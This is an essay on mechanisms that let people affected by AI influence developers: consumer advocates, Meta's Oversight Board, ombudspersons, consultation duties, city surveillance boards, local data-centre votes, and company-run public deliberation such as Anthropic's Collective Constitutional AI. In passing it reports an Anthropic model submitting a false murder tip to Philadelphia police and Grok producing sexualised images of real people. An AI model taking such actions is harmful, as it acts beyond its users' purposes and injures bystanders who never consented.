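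The advocate's power to fight the case gives the utility a reason to negotiate, even though the advocate doesn't make the decision. In a 2009 study of Florida, the economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving the state's advocate accounted for most of the price cuts utility customers had won over several decades.

This system has already affected AI companies in Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio was worried about building power lines for data centres that might never use them, which could leave other customers with the bill. The state's consumer advocate joined the utility and the commission's staff in a settlement that would make data centres bear more of that risk, while large technology companies supported a rival plan. The commission approved the settlement in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even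 if they use less.

Data centre developers' requests for power from AEP Ohio reportedly fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after that. Some of the missing requests were probably speculative, so construction may fall by much less. Still, households had helped bring about the rule through an official most of them couldn't name, and it changed the cost of building the computers that train and run AI models before the companies built them.

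An advocate for people affected by AI would be harder to set up because AI development has no equivalent of the rate case. A utility needs permission to raise its prices, but a developer generally doesn't need permission to start training a model. Giving an advocate the right to take part would achieve little unless a legislature also created a hearing, for example before a company could release a powerful model. The people a model might affect are also much harder to define than a state's electricity customers, and even those customers disagree about who should pay for what.

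### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The Board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, began taking cases in 2020. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to respond to these recommendations within 60 days but need not adopt them.

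In July 2024 the Board ruled on two AI-generated nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had removed the American image from Facebook and added it to a bank that automatically finds copies. An Instagram user had reported the Indian image, but Meta closed the report, and later the user's appeal, because nobody reviewed either within 48 hours. Meta took the image down only after the Board chose the case, and added it to the bank only after the Board asked why it wasn't there. The Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave the Indian image up.

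Meta said it had relied on news coverage when it decided to add the American image to the bank. The Board objected that many victims of deepfakes are not in the public eye, so they must either put up with the images or search for and report every copy. It wanted Meta to rewrite its rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" to focus on the lack of consent.

An earlier case did more to change Meta's general rules. After reviewing an altered video of Joe Biden, the Board called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent. In 2024 Meta began labelling a much wider range of AI-generated content and stopped removing manipulated videos that broke none of its other rules. The Board had recommended labels partly to protect free speech. But for someone who has been impersonated, a label is a weaker remedy than removal, so an independent reviewer doesn't always move a company in the direction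 non-users want.

People need an account on a Meta platform to appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, so someone who is impersonated but has no account depends on a user to bring the case. The Board's binding decisions also cover only individual posts. It can make Meta remove a fake image, but it can't make Meta change how an image generator is trained, and it has no power over other companies that develop these tools.

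Meta funds the Oversight Board through an independent trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It has reportedly promised at least $35 million a year through 2027. Meta can't take back what it has given, which protects the members from being punished for a particular ruling, but it can decline to give more. A utility can't cut off the consumer advocate's funding in this way, because the state sets the advocate's budget. After Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the Board could only criticise how it had done so.

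### How often institutions follow advice

Institutions seem to take up most of what ombudspersons recommend, although they can ignore them. The European Ombudsman reports that in 2025, EU institutions accepted 89% of the solutions it proposed during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions for improvement it made at the end. The Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented, or made progress on, about three quarters of its recommendations.

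These rates don't show how much institutions had to give up. Suppose an ombudsperson makes 80 suggestions that are easy to follow, such as answering a letter, and 20 that are hard, such as changing a policy that a powerful industry likes. If institutions follow 95% of the easy suggestions and 10% of the hard ones, the overall rate is 78%, the same as the EU's. Ombudspersons may also avoid making suggestions they expect an institution to refuse, which would raise the rate further.

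The Commission has refused more important requests. Anjinho recommended that it reconsider its refusal to release a report on the risks of the social network X, including passages that X had blacked out in the version it published, but the Commission did not. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she closed the case on 7 May 2026, more than a year and a half after the inquiry began, by criticising the Commission's reasoning, but the passages remained secret.

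Partial acceptance of a recommendation is harder to count. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) addressed three cases in which the Commission had prepared legislative proposals in a hurry. The Commission made commitments in response, but ClientEarth, an environmental law group that had complained about one of the proposals, reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found them "insufficiently concrete".

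Delay can do serious damage even when an ombudsperson is eventually proved right. In August 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly when it stopped their childcare benefits, and recommended that it compensate them. The families waited years for the money. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and it emerged that the authority had wrongly accused thousands of other parents of fraud and had used a self-learning risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

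## Consultation duties, community boards and local votes

An ombudsperson usually hears from people after a system has harmed them, as the Dutch parents found. Consultation duties require an organisation to ask affected people for their views before it uses their data or switches a system on.

Law professors Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) catalogue consultation duties in Europe and the United States in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*. They know of no law that requires a company or agency to follow the input it receives, and most of the rules they found don't strictly require consultation.

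| Rule | Who consults | Whom | When | If they consult nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations planning a high-risk use of personal data | The people in the data or their representatives, "where appropriate" | Before the use begins | A regulator can fine them, unless consultation wasn't appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Representatives of affected groups, if the organisation chooses | Before first use | Nothing, as long as they assess the risks |
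| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Companies assessing risky uses of personal data | "Relevant external parties", where appropriate | During the assessment | The list of contributors shows no outsiders |
| Washington and Colorado facial recognition laws | Government agencies | The public, through written comments and at least three meetings | Before they use the technology | They break the law |
| NIST's AI framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Affected communities, among others | Throughout a system's life | Nothing, because the framework is voluntary |

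The GDPR duty covers training most clearly, because a developer that scrapes personal data on a large scale will normally have to assess the risks first. But official guidelines suggest that a survey can be enough, which Kaminski and Malgieri call "wholly disappointing and inadequate". A developer could survey its account holders about a plan to train on their posts without asking the people described in those posts, such as a man whose illness a colleague wrote about. The guidelines also tell an organisation to record its reasons if it consults nobody or overrides the views it receives, but it doesn't have to publish those reasons, so outsiders rarely find out.

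Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe which groups a system is likely to affect and how it might harm them, but they don't have to consult those groups. A recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, says only that they could. The European Parliament wanted to require larger organisations to consult, but failed to secure this in the negotiations.

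The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, so the assessments under Article 27 will not be required until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

Article 27 applies to the organisation that uses a system, which is usually not the company that developed it. In a discussion that Steele summarises in *Connected Conversation*, Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that AI supply chains make it hard to find where public involvement would matter. A bank that consults its loan applicants can change its own lending rules or buy a different product, but it can't change the data the developer trained the system on. For developers, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include inviting civil society groups and trade unions into the design process.

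### The AI Act's advisory forum

Article 67 of the Act created a permanent advisory forum, which can comment on policy for many systems at once. The Commission chooses members for their "recognised expertise in the field of AI", so being affected by AI is not in itself a qualification. It chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from non-profit organisations, about a fifth. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, has one of those seats.

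The Commission took nine months after applications closed to finish choosing the forum's members, and announced them in June 2026. By then the forum had missed much of the work on guidelines for high-risk systems and most of the debate about postponing the rules for those systems.

The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected two co-chairs at the meeting, on 16 November. One works for the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and the other for Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, which the Commission may want their advice on. Agents are a good subject for the forum because bystanders such as the Philadelphia police have hardly anywhere else to raise their concerns.

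The forum mostly gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them. The Commission has to consult it about some technical standards, but never has to follow its advice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the forum must publish an annual report, which should help outsiders compare what members recommended with what the Commission did.

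### Oakland and Seattle

Some American cities have boards that advise on surveillance technology before the police can buy it.

In 2013 Oakland was planning a surveillance centre that would have combined video from many sources, including cameras in schools and public housing. Residents' objections led the council to limit the project to the port and the city to set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. At least six of the commission's nine members must live in Oakland. Under its by-laws, it should also include people with relevant expertise, such as a privacy lawyer, an auditor, a security engineer and someone from law enforcement who has worked with surveillance equipment. Since 2018 city departments have had to bring new surveillance technology to the commission before the council votes on it.

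The commission's clearest success came in 2019, when it backed a ban on facial recognition by city departments and the council passed one. But the council makes the final decision. In December 2025 it voted 7 to 1 to keep a network of nearly 300 cameras that track vehicles, under a $2.25 million contract with the company Flock. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reports that the city still hadn't signed the contract in August 2026.

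Seattle created its Community Surveillance Working Group in 2018. At least five of the seven members must represent organisations that serve heavily surveilled groups, such as immigrants and religious minorities. When a department wants a surveillance technology, the working group writes an assessment of how it could affect privacy and civil liberties. In 2024 most of the working group declined to support a police plan for street cameras and a centre to monitor them. The council approved the plan that October, and extended the cameras to more neighbourhoods a year later.

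Two cities are too few to establish a success rate, but the broader evidence isn't encouraging either. Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, who studied police advisory boards across the country in 2020, wrote that in many cases they "came to question the utility" of the boards.

Even when a board persuades a council to ban the city's use of a system, the developer only loses a customer. Oakland's ban on police use of facial recognition, for example, didn't prevent companies from training face recognition models on photographs of people in Oakland.

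### Why the advice has so little effect

Kaminski and Malgieri trace the weakness to an odd alliance between community activists, who wanted the power to refuse a technology, and regulators and companies, who wanted a flexible way to manage risks. The resulting laws use the activists' language about participation but don't give communities the power to refuse.

Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, a company could defend itself against the state's attorney general by showing that it had followed NIST's framework. Because the framework's guidance on consultation is voluntary, a company that consulted a community, heard a serious objection and went ahead anyway could still count as compliant. The public and the attorney general might never hear about the objection.

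The other problem is that none of the laws in the catalogue provides money for the people who are supposed to take part. If 400 public bodies each assess one system a year and ask the same disability charity for two days of help, the charity needs 800 working days a year, or nearly four full-time employees. It would probably refuse most of the requests, or send somebody with no time to read the documents. A letter from Quebec in Issues' *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation* complains that research projects often ask community groups for unpaid contributions before letting them participate.

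The simplest of the proposed remedies is to make companies explain why they did not consult outsiders. An early draft of California's privacy rules would have required this, but the November 2024 draft said only that a company "may" involve them. Rules could also require companies to report each objection they overrode. I think such reports would do more than another invitation to consult, because a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could later use them to show that the company had known about a danger.

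The paper also favours public money for participants, perhaps from fines or a tax on technology companies. It acknowledges that stricter duties have drawbacks, since small companies might struggle to comply and the best-funded groups could speak over the most vulnerable ones.

### A group right to contest AI systems

Kaminski and Malgieri end with a stronger proposal, which is to let groups contest automated decisions when a system discriminates against a community or harms it in some other way. The GDPR already lets individuals contest some automated decisions. In one version of the proposal, enough individual challenges would force an organisation to reassess the system, redesign it and tell the regulator. A very large number could lead the regulator to recall the system. In another version, a single challenge by a representative could reopen the decisions about everybody in the group.

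The second version looks better to me. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people who want to rent a flat, and 500 of them, or 5%, must challenge it to force a reassessment. The system unfairly rejects wheelchair users, but only 300 of the applicants use a wheelchair. They can't reach the threshold even if they all complain, and many won't complain because they don't know that software rejected them. A representative could seek a reassessment with one clear case. Someone would still have to decide who may represent wheelchair users, a difficulty Oakland and Seattle also faced when they chose their boards.

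A right to trigger a recall would give people leverage over developers, who would have to consider a possible recall before releasing a system. But it suits people the system makes decisions about. A novelist whose book is in a training set and a guest whose voice Otter recorded have no decision to contest.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities could decide local measures on data centres, a power that advisory boards lack. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

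Voters approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month pauses. In Grove City, Ohio, large developments will now need voters' approval, including any that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity. In Wilmington, also in Ohio, voters refused to rezone four areas of land where companies could have built data centres.

But nine of the 40 results were non-binding, so Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the results by writing that voters in every town but one banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Mahoney also reports that more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives. This matters as much as the results, because those residents didn't have to wait for a council or a company to ask their opinion.

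The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where it defeated a measure closer to a consultation duty than a ban. Large projects would have needed an independent technical review, a public hearing and written reasons before the city approved them. Voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the measure, has objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres. Supporters told the Minot Daily News that a campaign against the measure played a major part in the result (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

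The industry had another success on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was on the financing (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), and construction had already begun.

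### Why neighbours can refuse a building but not a model

American states let towns and counties decide how people may use land. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 in a case about Euclid, Ohio. A company that wants to build on farmland usually has to get it rezoned, and in 1976 the Court allowed Eastlake, another Ohio city, to put such changes to a popular vote. Ohio's constitution also gives city residents the right to initiatives and referendums. This probably helps to explain why 21 of the 41 data center measures were in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

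Zoning is an old way of dealing with externalities such as noise. It gives neighbours a say because they live nearby, without requiring them to own a copyright or prove an injury.

Local votes have limited power. A developer that has permits and has begun building can often finish the project even if voters later oppose it. Harwood's council had rezoned 320 acres for the company Applied Digital in September 2025, and the measure on the ballot wouldn't have affected that project. A state legislature can usually override a town's ban. People who live just outside the town can't vote in its elections, even if they can hear the cooling fans.

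Zoning also deals with what a building does to its surroundings. Voters in Defiance, Ohio, could ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. They would have had trouble defending a rule that let the same building stream films but not train AI models, and an inspector could not easily tell which it was doing. Such a ban also would not stop a developer from training a model in Texas on posts by people in Defiance.

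Most voters probably weren't thinking about training. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres.

Local votes can sometimes be about a technology itself. In the same elections, voters rejected automated licence plate readers, according to Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026). Oakland's council chose to keep cameras of this kind. But such a vote concerns what a local government uses, so the developer mainly loses a customer, as with Oakland's ban on facial recognition.

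### Do the projects simply move?

Many of them probably do, though I know of no good count. A developer can train a model equally well in any building with enough power and chips, so it can search a wider area for a site than a supermarket can.

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from a data centre. A town bans it, and moving to the next-best site would cost the company $200 million more, plus $300 million from the delay. The company moves, because it can still earn $1.5 billion. It would give up only if every other site cost it at least $2 billion more. The first few bans therefore mainly shift the burden to another town. As more towns refuse, the remaining sites get worse and the bans begin to limit how much computing power companies can build, which could slow AI training everywhere.

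A refusal can also change a project without moving it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre whose developer had planned to use city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water.

If some towns vote to keep data centres out, the projects may move to towns where nobody had the time or money to collect signatures. Communities of colour could then get more of them. Mahoney writes that data centres are already more likely to be in these communities, and traces the national opposition back to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from xAI's facility there.

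A statewide rule would be harder to avoid than a local one, although a developer could still build across the border in Indiana. In an October poll cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

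## Public deliberation run by AI companies

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public for their views on how AI models should behave. The public has no legal right to vote on this, unlike Ohio towns, which can vote on data centres because the law gives them power over land. Some of the companies' projects are public deliberation in the full sense, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving an opinion, while others are closer to elaborate surveys.

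### How 1,002 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

Anthropic ran the best-documented of these experiments in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The company had written that constitution itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the partners had members of the public write another constitution and then trained a model on it.

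A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The organisers first asked people what they had recently read about and what they had discussed with friends or family, and invited only those who picked generative AI both times. Pilots without this filter had received more spam.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They couldn't discuss the statements with one another, and Huang and colleagues think discussion might have produced a more considered result.

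Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. By July 2026 an Anthropic model could make reports, and it submitted the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two:

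score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement liked by 90% of each group scores 0.81. One liked by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second scores only 0.38, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, both fell below the cut-off.

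*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. If the two groups support a statement equally, it passes with about 85% support in each, so nearly 15% of the participants could reject it and it would still pass. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to put them in their own group.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

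### What the public's principles changed

In Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring system, then trains the chatbot to give responses that score well. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's, and kept everything else the same, so differences between the models should come from the principles.

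| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The points are Elo scores. A gap of 22 means that raters preferred Anthropic's version about 53% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The bias test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The drop in disability bias was comparatively large, and the public had written a principle about disability that Anthropic's list lacked.

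The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's placed more emphasis on impartiality and on answers that are easy to understand. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on the public's principles explained that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. The researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

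The public's list was not clearly better for non-users than Anthropic's. It favored the response that "least invades privacy", while Anthropic's favored the one with the least "personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". Only Anthropic's list included respect for everyone's reputation. But the public's list had more principles about accuracy, which should help people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. It also included avoiding harm to "the user or anyone else".

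### Do later Claude models use them?

Participants read in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" at a leading AI company. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. That is the only well-documented case of the experiment affecting a commercial Claude model.

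In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long explanation of how the company wants Claude to think and behave. The law professor Gilad Abiri complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the new document neither mentions the experiment nor incorporates any of its lessons. The complaint about lessons is harder to prove, because Anthropic wants Claude to draw on a full range of religious, secular and political viewpoints, which is close to the impartiality the public asked for. But the company might have chosen this anyway, and nobody outside it can trace a line in the current constitution back to the 2023 votes.

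The experiment is therefore mostly of historical interest. It showed that a developer can train a model on the public's rules with little or no loss of performance, but the developer has no obligation to do so again.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on the results and announced a new team to bring public input into its models. According to OpenAI, some grant winners found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which is a problem for anyone trying to hear from people AI has harmed.

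The largest result of this work so far is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment directly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

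OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, which may have made it agree with people more often.

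Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, including clearer wording for rules that were already meant to do what participants wanted. It deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not check with participants that the proposals reflected what they meant.

OpenAI was cautious about loosening its rules, partly because participants had judged each response in isolation. They hadn't considered whether somebody could use a more permissive model to aim political propaganda at huge numbers of people, and they had judged erotica without weighing children's safety. Many of the people at risk in both cases are non-users, and OpenAI's staff, not the public, raised their interests.

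OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, which its customers can't override. A rule that protects non-users usually has to be at this level, because the customer may be the person who wants to break it. If a man asks for a fake nude of his colleague, a default that he can switch off doesn't protect her. Public input therefore has less influence over the rules that non-users most need.

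### Forums on chatbots and agents

Meta has used Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then answer the survey again. The second answers are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held Meta's third Community Forum, on generative AI, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) examines their answers. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its systems, but that "the commitment is very real".

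Tech Policy Press reports that a recurring theme in two deliberative forums on chatbots and agents was that people accepted many uses as long as they were properly informed. That condition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it protects a guest on a call with a Granola user less, because the guest may not know the software is running.

AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages and buying things, affect people who don't use them more directly than chatbots do. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a public deliberation on agents, the Industry-Wide Forum, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people from the United States and India considered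 questions including how agents should handle high-stakes decisions and privacy.

When a university runs a single forum for six companies, it is harder for any of them to hide an unfavorable result or tailor the questions to its own product. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the strongest models, were not among the six.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led Anthropic's researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests when it had the tool. This is a rare example of outsiders visibly affecting a developer's research. However, Anthropic chose the participants and promised only that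 their ideas "might inform" its work.

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, in its first study to include people who don't use AI. Of the people who didn't use AI, 70% worried about it taking jobs, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day, so a company that hears only from its users will probably underestimate this concern. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, yet the companies still make the final decisions in all of these projects.

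### Two people in a thousand

Reaching people who don't use AI is different from reaching people harmed by someone else's use of it. A woman who talks to ChatGPT every day may still be the target of a fake sexual image that a stranger made with another company's tool.

Assume, purely for illustration, that 1 adult in 500 has been the target of such an image. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include two of them on average. The chance that it includes none is

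(1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 0.135,

or about 13.5%. A citizens' panel of 100 people would have no targets about 82% of the time.

Even if both of the expected two people take part, they have little influence. If the organisers split 1,000 people into discussion groups of ten, at least 98 of the 100 groups will include neither of them. Their votes can move the result by only 0.2 percentage points. In the Polis experiment, they would almost certainly not have formed their own opinion group, so a statement could easily have passed even if both of them opposed it.

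A larger sample solves only part of the problem. A survey the size of Anthropic's would include about 104 targets, enough to compare their answers with everyone else's, but they would make up only 0.2% of the sample.

Entry conditions can further reduce the representation of non-users. The filter in Anthropic's 2023 experiment excluded anyone who had been affected by generative AI but didn't know much about it. OpenAI required English, but its models also affect people who can't read English, for instance when a user asks for a false story in Swahili about a neighbour.

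Random samples work well for questions in which most people have a similar stake, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election, but badly for decisions that greatly harm a few people and don't harm most others.

### Recruiting the people most affected

In *Participatory AI?* (2025), Meg Young argues that companies should start by seeking out the people most likely to be harmed. She warns that forums such as Meta's can dilute these people's concerns with the opinions of people who have less at stake, and often produce very abstract advice. Someone who has spent a week trying to get a fake nude of herself removed will probably have more specific suggestions about what an image tool should refuse.

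Finding these people is expensive. At a rate of 1 in 500, organisers would have to screen about 50,000 people at random to find 100 targets, which would cost $100,000 if each screening cost $2. Recruiting through victim support groups would be cheaper, but it would miss people who never sought help and those who don't know that an image exists. The organisers would also be asking people to tell an AI company about sexual abuse, so they would need strict privacy rules and probably trained counsellors.

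They would then have to decide how much the targets' votes should count. Suppose 100 targets join 900 other people. If the organisers weight the results to match the population, the targets' votes count for 0.2% again. They could instead treat the targets as a separate group in the Polis formula. A rule that 95% of the others and 30% of the targets support would score 0.285 and fail.

But other affected groups would have an equally good claim to this treatment, and each new group makes it harder for any rule to pass. With five groups, a rule that 90% of every group supports scores 0.59, well below Anthropic's cut-off. The organisers would have to lower the cut-off or choose which groups deserve a veto.

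Young also acknowledges that community-led projects tend to produce small systems for particular places, while commercial developers sell one system almost everywhere. A company could reasonably use both methods, asking a random sample about a chatbot's general manner and asking people targeted by fake images about its image tool.

### What the companies' rules say about outsiders

Under Claude's constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (operators), and users. Claude should still consider the interests and wellbeing of people who are not principals. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation".

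That makes sense for a negotiator, since a human lawyer would do the same. It also means outsiders have to rely on Claude's ethics for protection. Askell and colleagues say that being ethical should generally take priority over being helpful to users, so in principle a stranger's interests can outweigh a customer's request. They leave most decisions about how to weigh the two to Claude's judgement.

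OpenAI's Model Spec had more specific rules in 2025, including rules on protecting people's privacy and respecting creators' rights. A photographer or a private individual can at least learn from these what to expect.

Neither document gives outsiders a way to enforce it. The companies write the rules, train the models on them, test the results and decide when to change the rules. Somebody whose privacy a model violates may have a claim under data protection or privacy law, but usually not under the company's own rules, because the company has no contract with them. A consumer regulator might act against a company that misled the public about its product, but this would be difficult in Anthropic's case because Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

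The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Abiri notes that Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. People an army is watching or targeting have more at stake than almost any other non-users, and they can't find out which rules apply.

### Is it just publicity?

Critics suspect that companies ask for the public's views mainly to look democratic. On Arnstein's ladder, nearly all of these projects count as tokenism.

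The best evidence from inside the industry is *Going Public* (2023), for which Lara Groves and three colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally believed in participation but described it as expensive and scattered across teams, and some worried about exploiting participants. The study concluded that participants had no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting effect on the labs.

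They also found that companies had no incentive to be open about their use of participation. This fits the publicity theory poorly, because a company that wanted good publicity would presumably advertise its projects. More likely, the staff who run these projects are sincere but have little power over products. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic. He says that its research arm showed that public input works and its product arm ignored the evidence, but he doesn't accuse the company of bad faith.

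Even sincere projects can mislead people. Huang and colleagues recognised that they might be invoking democratic legitimacy for a company's decisions, and that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. Participants in their experiment could propose rules for a chatbot's answers. The moderators would presumably have removed a proposal that Anthropic stop training on pirated books, because a model couldn't follow it when choosing between two responses.

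Defenders of deliberation reply that non-binding advice can influence decisions if participants choose the subject and the people in charge have to respond. The German-speaking region of Belgium has worked this way since 2019. A permanent council of citizens picks topics for citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. The regional parliament must debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any.

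An AI company could copy much of this. A standing panel with seats reserved for non-users could choose to discuss topics the company might prefer to avoid, such as image tools or training data. Meta already has to respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations, and OpenAI chose to publish its reasons for rejecting some proposals from its 2025 study. If a company had to respond to the panel before releasing a model, it would hear objections while it could still change the model easily.

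But the Belgian system also depends on elections. Politicians who give poor reasons for ignoring an assembly may lose their seats, but the public can't vote out the executives of an AI company.

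## What changed Grok's image tool

Users of X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, generate sexualised pictures of real people. Regulators, courts and lawmakers in several countries put pressure on xAI over the feature within a year, so their approaches can be compared. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, though many court papers still use the old name.

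### Fifteen days from opening to paywall

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. A reporter soon found that it would make nude videos of a famous singer even though he or she hadn't asked for nudity, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which began the main lawsuit. xAI continued to advertise the mode to subscribers.

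X users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture. At first only paying subscribers could do this, but xAI opened the feature to everyone on 24 December 2025. Grok posted the results publicly, so a stranger could alter a woman's photograph and publish the fake with a single request.

Use grew fastest after Musk posted about the trend. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* cites a New York Times count of about 300,000 images in the nine days before his post and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards, roughly an 18-fold increase in the daily rate. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million, including pictures of men and children.

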